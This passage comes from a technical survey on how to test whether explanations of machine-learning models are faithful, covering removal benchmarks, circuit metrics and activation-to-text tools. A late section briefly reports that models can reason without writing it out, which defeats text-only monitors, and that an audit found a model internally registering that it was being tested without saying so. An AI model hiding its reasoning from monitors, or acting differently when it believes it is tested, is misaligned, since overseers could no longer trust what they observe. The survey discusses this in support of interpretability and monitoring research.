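A convincing fill can also restore the information that the evaluator meant to remove. For an applicant with a letter, the most plausible value for a missing job is "yes". If the evaluator fills in "yes", removing the job doesn't change the output of any of the four models. The inputs are realistic, but the test cannot distinguish C from D, because they differ only on applicants who never occur.

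### Training the model to expect gaps

Visible gaps in a text do less harm to a fidelity test if the model has learned to handle them. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 16 text-classification datasets. They hid a random share of the tokens, from none to all, in half of each training batch and left the other half intact. The resulting models classified intact texts as well as models with ordinary fine-tuning did. When every token was hidden, the ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class, but the models trained with hidden tokens did not.

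They also tested whether the masked texts were still unfamiliar to the model. Earlier removal tests had assumed they were not. They compared the model's internal values on texts masked according to each explanation with its values on randomly masked texts. The comparison consistently showed no sign of unfamiliarity only after the special training. This does not prove that the masked texts were familiar, since a statistical test can miss a real difference.

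Next, they masked the top-ranked tokens in steps, recalculated the explanation after each step, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from random masking. A score of 0 means no better than random, and 100 means that the model immediately became as inaccurate as it was with every token hidden. On film-review sentences, plain gradients scored 40, one version of gradient times input scored −12, and leave-one-out weights scored 171. Scores can exceed 100 when an explanation separates evidence for the prediction from evidence against it, because masking only the evidence for it can push the model to the opposite answer. Methods that use masking did best, as the researchers expected, since the special training suits them.

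The training took up to about twice as many passes through the data, and some runs of the larger RoBERTa failed on synthetic reasoning tasks. A more serious restriction is that the organisation has to deploy the specially trained model, and the procedure can't test a model already in use.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) gets around this by fine-tuning a copy of the model on randomly masked inputs. It then tests each explanation on the copy by removing a random subset of the features the explanation selects, never more than the share removed during fine-tuning. The same copy works for every explanation method, and the training masks can't leak the answer as ROAR's do, because they don't depend on the explanations. But the copy may differ from the original. If the bank fine-tunes a copy of model C with the job sometimes hidden, the copy will probably learn to use the letter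 instead, and the test will understate how much C depends on the job.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen and colleagues, August 2026) makes familiarity part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only if its weights predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance ("agreement") and the model's training covered those changes or prepared it for them ("validity"). Their language model, Steerling-8B, was trained to reconstruct hidden tokens, so hiding a token is a valid change for it.

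This rule would leave the bank with only three valid changes to the applicant who has all three features. The bank could remove the home, the job and letter together, or everything, because no other removal produces an applicant who occurs in the data. For model A, these changes rule out the leave-one-out weights, but not the Shapley values, (0.5, 0, 0.3), or any other weights that give the home 0.3 and the job and letter a total of 0.5. The rule avoids the confusion over impossible applicants, but leaves no evidence for how to divide the credit between the job and the letter.

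### Tests that reward the wrong thing

Even a test on familiar inputs may reward something other than fidelity. Song, Cha and Seo's *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a workshop in 2026) found that ROAR favours blurred heatmaps. Smoothing heatmaps with two standard image filters improved their scores, even though the filters don't use the model and so can't add information about it. If ROAR measured only that information, the scores should not have improved.

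They did improve, in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 with the other. ROAD had the same weakness, with improvements in 76 and 78 of the 81 comparisons. These covered three image collections, nine heatmaps (including controls) and three removal levels. Many of the differences were small, but their direction was consistent.

The shape of the removed region explains much of this. Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random from photographs of birds, then retrained the network. The retrained network was 71 per cent accurate when they removed scattered pixels but 28 per cent accurate when they removed a single rectangle, although neither choice used the model. A network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours, but not a whole missing wing. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two most successful methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, seemed to remove whole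 objects, so part of that success may come from the shape of the heatmaps.

Song and colleagues also prove that a heatmap can lose all its information about the model and still get a better ROAR score. In their example, the input is two independent coin flips and the label is the first flip. The original heatmap ranks the first or second flip higher, depending on the model. A processing step then replaces it with a heatmap that ranks the first flip higher for every model. Removing the top-ranked flip now always destroys the label information, which improves the score.

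They still consider ROAR useful, but advise against ranking methods by it alone and suggest reporting each heatmap's smoothness alongside the score. Their experiments used only images, so the bias may take another form in text or tables.

### Cases with known answers

An evaluator can check whether a test measures fidelity by running it where the right explanation is known, most simply on a model with a known formula. For model C and the applicant with all three features, the correct ranking is "job, home, letter", which has an AOPC of 0.700 with a baseline of zero. The reverse ranking gets 0.367, so the test passes. If the evaluator instead fills in a missing job from the letter, and a missing letter from the job, both rankings get 0.367 and the test fails.

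Planting features in data is more realistic but less certain. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar describe earlier work in which researchers added artificial clues to real texts, trained models on those texts, and checked whether attribution methods found the clues. The results varied with the model and the task, so a method that finds planted clues may still fail on the model of interest. The evaluator also has to confirm that the model uses the clue, for example by moving it to texts of another class and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly. Hooker and colleagues knew which features in their artificial data were informative, but their model also used other features.

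*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images that combine a shape and a digit, only one of which determines the label. One model is trained to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. When both models receive the same image, a good explanation should highlight a different part for each.

Another approach is to make explanations worse on purpose. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to an explanation, then checked whether each test ranked the noisier versions lower. The table gives the correlation between the test's ranking and the expected one when the evaluator removes the most important pixels first. I reversed the signs of the published figures so that 1 means the rankings match perfectly and −1 means the test's ranking is backwards. "Partial removal" means removing a random part of the selected pixels without fine-tuning the model.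 Grad-CAM produces coarse heatmaps from a network's later layers.

| Explanation and dataset | Full removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

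For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the explanations almost exactly backwards. F-Fidelity did best overall, but partial removal matched it in the other three rows, so much of the benefit may come from removing less rather than from fine-tuning. On film-review sentences, even full removal recovered the expected order almost perfectly.

These experiments assume that the original explanation was good, since noise cannot make an explanation worse if it is already no better than random. This is reasonable for SmoothGrad-Squared, which did well under ROAR. It is less safe for integrated gradients, which Zheng and colleagues used for text and time series, because that method had failed to beat random rankings on images.

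### Randomising the model's weights

A related check tests the explanation method itself. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), reasoned that an explanation should change when the model loses what it has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones and compared the heatmaps before and after. They did this for all layers at once, for one layer after another cumulatively, and for a single layer with the others left intact. A second version compares heatmaps from the trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels.

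The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* reports that guided backpropagation and the related Guided Grad-CAM were insensitive to what the network had learned, even though they had performed well on other metrics. A heatmap that barely changes when the network is randomized is little help in finding out what the network learned.

Later studies made failures harder to interpret. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on how the researcher randomises the weights and measures similarity. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that it also depends on the data. Guided backpropagation passed on the paper's two-object tasks, where the check gave no reason to prefer plain gradients. Part of the difficulty may be that a picture with one object on an empty background leaves little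 else to highlight, whatever the network has learned.

Passing the weight-randomisation test is also weak evidence. The test can expose a method that ignores the model, but it cannot show that a method describes the model correctly. A method that output fresh random numbers each time would pass easily, because its heatmaps would never resemble each other.

### How reliable the metrics are

If a metric ranks explanation methods differently on every image, a result from a few images is worth little. Tomsett and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), measured this with a statistic from psychology, Krippendorff's alpha. They treated each image as a judge who ranks the methods, and computed

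α = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between images and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that agreement is no better than chance. Suppose a metric prefers one of two methods on eight images out of ten. About 36 per cent of pairs of images disagree, compared with 53 per cent expected by chance, so alpha is only about 0.32.

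The study found large inconsistencies in the rankings. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, the metrics also correlated weakly with each other, the best method by one metric was often the worst by another, and some results depended strongly on settings that the metrics' inventors had not documented. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) proposes raising alpha by changing how the classifier is trained. This could help researchers who compare explanation methods, but not an auditor who has to assess the model as it is.

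A metric can have a low alpha without being faulty, because one explanation method may really describe the model better than another on some images and worse on others. A high alpha doesn't establish that the metric measures fidelity, either. For example, a metric that always ranked the blurriest heatmap highest could have an alpha of 1. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) treats reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient.

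In *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022), Chan and colleagues addressed validity more directly with a measure called diagnosticity, the probability that a metric rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. Since nobody knows which of two explanations of a real model is more faithful, they estimated diagnosticity by how often the metric rated an attribution method's output above a random explanation. The estimate is good only if the method's explanations are usually more faithful than random ones, and ROAR's results cast doubt on that for some methods.

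A follow-up, *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for a normalised form of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. "Soft" versions, which remove part of each token according to its weight, reached 0.529 and 0.462. Random guessing would score 0.5, so these are poor results unless ties account for the shortfall. Which attribution methods scored best also depended on the metric.

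*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to explanations in ordinary language. To be more certain which of two explanations is faithful, researchers edit what the model has learned. For instance, if a model denies that Rihanna is a researcher because it has learned that she is a singer, an explanation that cites how many albums she has made is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

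### An order of checks

An evaluator can run the cheapest checks first and stop if the test fails one.

1. **Compare with random explanations of the same form.** They should select as many features as the real explanation and, for images, have regions of similar size and smoothness. Otherwise a real heatmap could win on shape alone.
2. **Run the test on a known answer.** A small model with a written formula is enough to catch gross errors, provided that its features are correlated in the same way as the real ones. Researchers who study a model's internal steps can also use networks with known circuits.
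3. **Repeat the test with a second baseline.** Switching from zero to values sampled from past applicants reversed the order of two rationales for model A, which a bank that tried only one baseline would have missed.
4. **Look at the variation across inputs.** The evaluator should report how often one explanation beats another as well as the average difference. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that judging a few examples by eye invites cherry-picking. Pereira and colleagues separated the cases that all their models predicted correctly from those that all of them got wrong, which can show whether an average hides poor explanations of the errors.

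If the tests still disagree, the evaluator should check whether they test the same claim. If they do not, as with comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which result matters depends on the explanation's purpose, and Shanklin and colleagues point out that reliability cannot settle that choice. If two versions of the same test disagree because of the baseline or the fill, and the purpose gives no reason to prefer either version, the evaluator should report that the evidence does not establish which explanation is more faithful. Averaging the results would make the winner depend on which tests were included.

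## Testing explanations of a model's internal steps

Changing the inputs could not distinguish the job-first program from the letter-first one, so a claim about internal steps needs a different test. The evaluator overwrites an internal value and checks whether the output changes as the claim predicts. Such interventions are the main evidence in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs.

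### One exchange of values

Two more programs for model A illustrate this. The max program stores *h* = max(*a*, *b*) and outputs 0.1 + 0.5*h* + 0.3*c*. The sum program stores *q* = *a* + *b* and *p* = *ab*, and outputs 0.1 + 0.5(*q* − *p*) + 0.3*c*. When *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, *a* + *b* − *ab* equals max(*a*, *b*), so the programs give the same output on all eight inputs.

Suppose a researcher claims that *h* in the max program and *q* in the sum program each carry max(*a*, *b*), which is 1 if the applicant has a job, a letter or both, and 0 otherwise. To test this, the evaluator runs each program on a base input, (0, 0, 1), an applicant who has only a home and scores 0.4. The evaluator then runs it on a source input, (1, 1, 0), an applicant with a job and a letter but no home, and copies the value of *h* or *q* from that run into the base run. If the claim is right, the program should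 now return 0.9, as it would for a homeowner with a job or a letter.

Copying *h* gives 0.9. Copying only *q* gives 1.4, because *q* becomes 2 while *p* stays at 0. The claim about *q* is therefore wrong. Copying both *q* and *p* gives 0.9, so together they encode max(*a*, *b*).

Researchers call this exchange an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the explanation correctly predicts the output after the exchange. The false claim about *q* is 62.5 per cent accurate over all 64 pairs of inputs and 50 per cent accurate over the 16 pairs made from inputs in the bank's data. In those 16 pairs, every success comes from a pair with the same job and letter, where the exchange changes nothing. An evaluator should therefore report accuracy separately for the pairs where the explanation predicts a change.

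### Circuits and their three criteria

Most claims about large networks concern which parts produce a given behavior. *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), defines a circuit as a set of nodes and edges in the network's computation. A node might be an attention head, one of the parallel units in an attention layer, and an edge carries information from one node to another. To test a circuit, the evaluator ablates everything outside it, replacing each part's value with zero, its average, or its value on a counterfactual input (a chosen alternative to the original).

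A well-known early circuit concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues (2022) identified attention heads in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, that produce this answer. They judged the circuit by three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone behaves like the full model on the task.
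- Completeness: the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task. When the evaluator ablates the same parts in the circuit and in the full model, the two should still behave alike.
- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing unnecessary.

A network for model A could have separate units for the job, the letter and the home, with an output that uses the larger of the job and letter values. The evaluator tests an applicant with all three features and ablates a unit by setting it to the value it has for an applicant with none of them. The circuit made up of the job and home units is faithful because it returns 0.9, the same as the full network. It is not complete, because ablating the job unit lowers the circuit's output to 0.4, while the full network still returns 0.9 by using the letter.

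Adding the letter unit makes the circuit complete. Ablating that unit alone changes nothing, but ablating it after the job unit is gone lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4. Wang and colleagues' test of minimality allows for such backups because it measures whether a part matters after the evaluator has removed some of the others.

### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness as a ratio:

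faithfulness = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)]

Here *m* is a measure of behaviour, *C* is the circuit, *N* is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every part ablated. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the network, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated network.

The table applies this to the max program and the applicant with all three features. The circuit contains only the path from the home to the output, and *m* is the score. The averages again assume that 80 per cent of past applicants had a job and a letter and 20 per cent owned a home.

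| Source of the ablated values | Circuit | Everything ablated | Full program | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with nothing | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.375 |
| Average applicant | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Applicant with a job and a letter only | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |

The same circuit is poor, fair or perfect depending on the ablation. The perfect result in the last row is correct, because with that counterfactual the only thing left to explain is the difference the home makes, and the home's path explains all of it.

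Miller and colleagues (2024) found that faithfulness scores for circuits in language models are highly sensitive to how researchers carry out the ablation. Mueller and colleagues cite them to support the point that the counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, if a researcher replaces a name in the Mary and John sentence with a random name, the circuit has to explain how the model prefers the right name to a random one, rather than how it produces the right name at all.

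Mueller and colleagues use counterfactual values because the part takes each of these values on some input, which may not be true of zeros and averages. The combination of values can still be unrealistic. No applicant gives the sum program both *q* = 2 and *p* = 0, and this combination made it output 1.4, which is not a valid probability.

### Results for circuits

The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues covers four tasks: the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Methods for finding circuits usually score every edge by importance and keep the edges that score above a cut-off. The benchmark measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and plots a curve, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off.

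It summarises the curve in two ways because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. The area under the curve is larger for circuits that perform the task well. The area between the curve and 1, called the circuit–model distance, is smaller for circuits that behave like the model, and 0 is best. The two measures can conflict. For example, when the ablated value is zero, a circuit for the sum program that omits *p*, which lowers the score, returns 1.4 for the applicant with all three features. Its faithfulness is 1.625, which improves the area under the curve but worsens the distance. Someone explaining the model should use the distance.

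The table gives this distance for some of the methods. Exact patching replaces the value on one edge at a time and records the effect, while attribution patching estimates the effect from gradients. For the last column, the researchers trained a network to contain a known circuit. The column gives the probability that a method ranks an edge in that circuit above an edge outside it, so higher is better and 0.5 is chance.

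| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
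| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average across the benchmark. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effects of removing each edge alone may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The methods rank differently when they are judged by how well they recover the known circuit. On GPT-2 Small, average values gave a distance almost ten times as large as counterfactual values did, but recovered the known circuit slightly better. Information flow routes, a method that doesn't intervene, recovered it as well as the overall winner did. The benchmark scores every circuit with counterfactual ablation, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles the setting in which the counterfactual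 methods search. These results make it risky to treat a small distance as proof that a method found the right edges. They don't show that the distance ranks methods wrongly, because they come from different networks and there is only one known circuit.

Neither summary tests completeness. Both favour circuits that become faithful at a small size, so a method scores no higher for including the letter unit once it has the job unit. *MIB*'s successor, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), reports that the most effective new approaches combined several methods or filtered out components whose contributions were unstable. Such filtering may reduce noise but could also discard a backup component that matters only on some inputs.

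### Results for the meaning of internal values

The benchmark also tests claims about what an internal value represents. Mueller and colleagues hypothesise, for example, that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the model should carry a one and answer 42. For 30 + 47, it should carry nothing. If a researcher has found where the model stores the carried digit, copying it from the run on 30 + 47 into the run on 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

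A network may not store the digit in a single number. In the sum program, the difference between *q* and *p* carries max(*a*, *b*), but neither value does alone. An evaluator can express the two stored values as *q* − *p* and *q* + *p*, copy only the difference, and get the predicted 0.9. Distributed alignment search automates this by training a rotation of the network's internal values until the exchanges work as well as possible. Sparse autoencoders are more widely used and require no hypothesis. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations, the numbers the layer produces, as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once.

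The table shows each method's interchange-intervention accuracy, in per cent, at the layer where that method did best. The answer position is where the correct choice appears among the four answers to each of the easier science questions.

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Carried one, Gemma-2 | Carried one, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 88 | 84 | 35 | 65 |
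| Selected individual activations | 80 | 82 | 43 | 58 |
| Selected autoencoder features | 70 | 67 | 44 | 55 |

These figures support the claim about answer positions. The evidence for the claim about carrying is much weaker, at least in Gemma-2. Gemma-2 may not add by carrying, or it may store the digit somewhere the methods didn't test. The second can easily happen. For example, a researcher who tested only *q* in the sum program might conclude that the program never computes max(*a*, *b*).

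The autoencoder features were no better overall than the activations they were meant to clarify. Mueller and colleagues drop every example on which the model answers the base or source question wrongly, so the results apply only to cases where it answers both correctly.

High accuracy can be misleading if the method is too flexible. Distributed alignment search is trained and evaluated on the same measure, although on different examples. The successor study found substantial improvements from non-linear methods, which are even more flexible. A sufficiently flexible mapping might do part of the computation itself, and the evaluator would then wrongly attribute to the model a variable that the mapping had created. Applying the same method to a network with random weights would show how much accuracy the mapping can achieve when the network has learned nothing.

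### Replacement models and attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces an output, or one internal feature, back through the learned features that contributed to it. Researchers at Anthropic introduced these graphs for large language models in 2025. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) adapts the method to FLUX.1, an image generator, and describes each step of building a graph.

The researchers first train transcoders. Each transcoder imitates one of the network's feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, using a large set of features that are mostly inactive. For one prompt, the researchers replace each block with its transcoder and freeze the attention pattern at its values on that prompt. They also add an error term equal to the difference between the block's true output and the transcoder's. The resulting model is linear, so they can divide the total input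 to a chosen feature exactly among earlier features, error terms and the original input, apart from a constant.

The error terms guarantee that this local replacement model gives the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is no evidence that the features are right. A transcoder that always returned zero would match just as well, because the error term would contain its block's whole contribution. An evaluator should therefore measure what share of the influence passes through named features and what share through errors. Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't show why the model attended to one word rather than another.

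A typical graph for a feature in the image part of FLUX.1 has about 10,000 nodes, so Mazur and colleagues simplify it to make it readable. They merge copies of the same feature at different positions, then keep every error node and the features that account for 80 per cent of the influence. In the graph that remains, they keep the connections that account for 98 per cent of the influence. This pruning removes about nine in ten connections and increases the average relative error by about 4 percentage points. Each graph still explains only one feature at one step of image generation.

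A global replacement, without error terms for each input, gives a stricter measure of what learned features miss. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much performance a language model loses when its activations at one layer are passed through one of the best autoencoders then available. The model usually predicted only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq argued that papers obscured this by reporting the loss in prediction quality on a linear scale. For a strong model, a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large cut in training compute. The estimate is two years old and concerns autoencoders rather than transcoders, but the recommendation to convert lost performance into lost compute still makes sense.

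Mazur and colleagues test a graph by scaling a feature up or down, or reversing it, while the rest of the original network runs normally, and then judging the final image. In ten experiments, annotators compared images with and without the intervention, without knowing which was which. Suppressing features chosen from the graph corrected a habitual colour more often than suppressing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than intervening on features chosen because they were active at the same time. Many interventions will change an image somehow, so a useful graph should lead to better ones than a simpler method would.

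These successes are limited evidence about graphs in general because of how the cases were selected. Mazur and colleagues inspected about 2,000 features, built about 150 graphs, and kept those that suggested a testable hypothesis. They did not select graphs based on whether interventions later worked, but the results still cover only graphs that made sense to them.

Connections between features can also mislead researchers. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) discusses strong connections in a network's weights that are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. They can arise because many features share the same limited space. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections went unused across millions of tokens because the two features they linked were never active together. A researcher who relied on the weights alone could therefore describe a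 mechanism that never operates.

### Alternatives to a learned replacement

Some researchers think explanations should use a network's own neurons instead of a second, learned model. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that these neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. In a companion essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last-layer neurons in an improved image model are easy to interpret. Studying neurons directly avoids reconstruction error, and the benchmark result for autoencoder features gives the idea some support. But even when a neuron is easy to describe, researchers still need to intervene on it to show what it does.

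Madsen and colleagues build the explanation into the model instead. Steerling-8B has a layer of human-readable concepts just before its output, and the score for each possible word is exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions and an unnamed remainder. The concept layer has 4 per cent of the model's parameters. On average benchmark performance, Steerling-8B comes within about 10 per cent of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. But the exact sum covers only the last step. An explanation of how the earlier layers compute each concept from the text needs testing as much as any other claim about a mechanism.

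### Testing the size and direction of a feature's effect

An attribution method can also assign weights to learned features instead of inputs. The size of a weight is meant to show how strongly the feature affects the output, and its sign is meant to show whether the feature raises or lowers the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested size and sign separately on GPT-2 Small in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*.

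They ran film-review sentences through the model and used an autoencoder to convert the activations at one layer into 32,768 features. They trained probes to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and used SHAP and other methods to explain the probes. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the rank correlation between the weights and these changes. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

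| Explanation | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear probe, its own weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Neural probe, SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural probe, integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |

SHAP gave some indication of which features mattered but not of the direction of their effects, while the linear probe's raw weights gave some indication of direction but not of which features mattered. A single test that combined size and direction would have hidden this difference. The attribution methods for the neural probe agreed with each other much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

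SHAP may not be responsible for all of this, because it explained the probe, while the interventions tested GPT-2. The Shapley values are exact for the linear probe, so errors in calculating them can't explain the low correlations. The correlations may be low because the probe relies on information that GPT-2 doesn't use in the same way. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design because people who interpret features want to know about the language model.

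The weights in the table are averages over many sentences. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared them with weights for individual sentences, counting only active features and removing each one in turn. The averages did better on size for the neural probe (0.371 against 0.077), while the individual weights did better on direction (0.094 against −0.438). But 0.094 is barely a relationship, so the individual weights' advantage on direction comes mostly from how wrong the averages were.

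They also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, SHAP did so just 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. They suggest that deleting a word spreads small changes over many features. The study covers one small model, one layer and one task. The significant results for the linear probe did not hold up across repeated random selections of 20 features.

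### Can different explanations pass the same tests?

Different circuits can pass the same faithfulness test. In the network with separate units, the circuits "job and home" and "letter and home" are the same size and both score 1. Both fail the stricter test of completeness, which the circuit with all three units passes.

Different interpretations of a single value can also fit the data equally well. In the bank's data, the job and the letter always occur together, so the claims that *h* in the max program records "the job", "the letter", "at least one" or "both" all make the same predictions. Each claim has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent if the evaluator uses only real applicants, however many exchanges the evaluator runs. Copying *h* from an invented applicant with only a job gives the homeowner a score of 0.9, which rules out "the letter" and "both". Copying it from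 an invented applicant with only a letter rules out "the job", leaving only "at least one".

Other pairs of explanations both pass because both are true. In the sum program, *q* − *p* carries max(*a*, *b*). It is also true that *q* counts the job and the letter and that *p* records whether the applicant has both. This more detailed explanation correctly predicts the odd result of 1.4. An evaluator only needs to decide how much detail the explanation should have.

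Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treat this as a problem of identifiability, that is, of whether the available evidence could single out one answer even in principle. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which a brain scanner seemed to detect responses to human emotions in a dead salmon, because the analysis had not corrected for the number of tests. They point out that attribution, probes, autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The earlier objection to heatmaps that persist after weight randomisation applies here too, although an explanation of a random network could be accurate, since the network does compute something.

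The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and to test it against specific alternatives. For the max program, that means writing down "the job", "the letter" and "both" as the alternatives before choosing which applicants to use. This takes more work than showing that a favoured explanation passes a test, but the alternatives determine which interventions are informative.

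### Complete accounts and translation into text

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand neural networks fully by dividing them into interpretable components and describing how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) reports that a complete account has proved difficult and that the team has shifted to work that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

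Anthropic made this change partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example. Monitors that read only a model's text may then miss problems, so the team wants monitors that inspect its activations. Translating those activations into ordinary language is proving easier than fully explaining the mechanism.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to test explanations of a model's internal steps. They train one copy of the language model to turn an activation into a written description, and another copy to turn the description back into the activation. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed activation is close to the original. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*,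 the description of an activation partway through a couplet shows Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end the rhyme with "rabbit".

The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A close reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to recover the activation, but the two copies could encode some of that information in their choice of words, just as the highlighting systems described earlier could encode an answer in a highlight's position. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with independent methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

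An evaluator can test a description in the same way as the claim about *h*. For a description of the model planning to rhyme with "rabbit", the evaluator can change that word, convert the edited text back into an activation and insert it into the model. If the description is right, the couplet should now end with the new word. If the ending stays the same, the description may have reported information that was present but did not affect the rhyme.

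Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary results for a tool with a shorter readout, the J++ lens, which lists concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. It found the intermediate results that a model used in its reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did, partly because it discards noisy data when estimating how a layer affects the output. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

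## Testing whether explanations agree with predictions

An intervention tests one claim about one computation. Evaluators can also compare many explanations to look for conflicts, such as when two applicants get the same explanation but opposite decisions. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz built two measures on this idea in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022).

### Same explanation, same prediction

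Explanation–prediction consistency at an input *x* is the probability that another input with the same explanation gets the same prediction:

consistency(*x*) = Pr[*y*(*x*′) = *y*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*)]

Here *y*(*x*) is the label the model predicts, *e*(*x*) is the explanation, and *x*′ is a random input like those the model will face in use. Averaging over all inputs gives a single score for the explanation method.

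Rule sufficiency covers every input to which the explanation applies, including inputs that received a different explanation:

rule sufficiency(*x*) = Pr[*y*(*x*′) = *y*(*x*), given that *e*(*x*) applies to *x*′]

Dasgupta and colleagues call this "sufficiency". In their example, a classifier labels a photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Another photograph with a zebra should then get the same label, even if its own explanation is "contains a baobab tree". ERASER uses the name "sufficiency" for a different measure, based on a drop in score.

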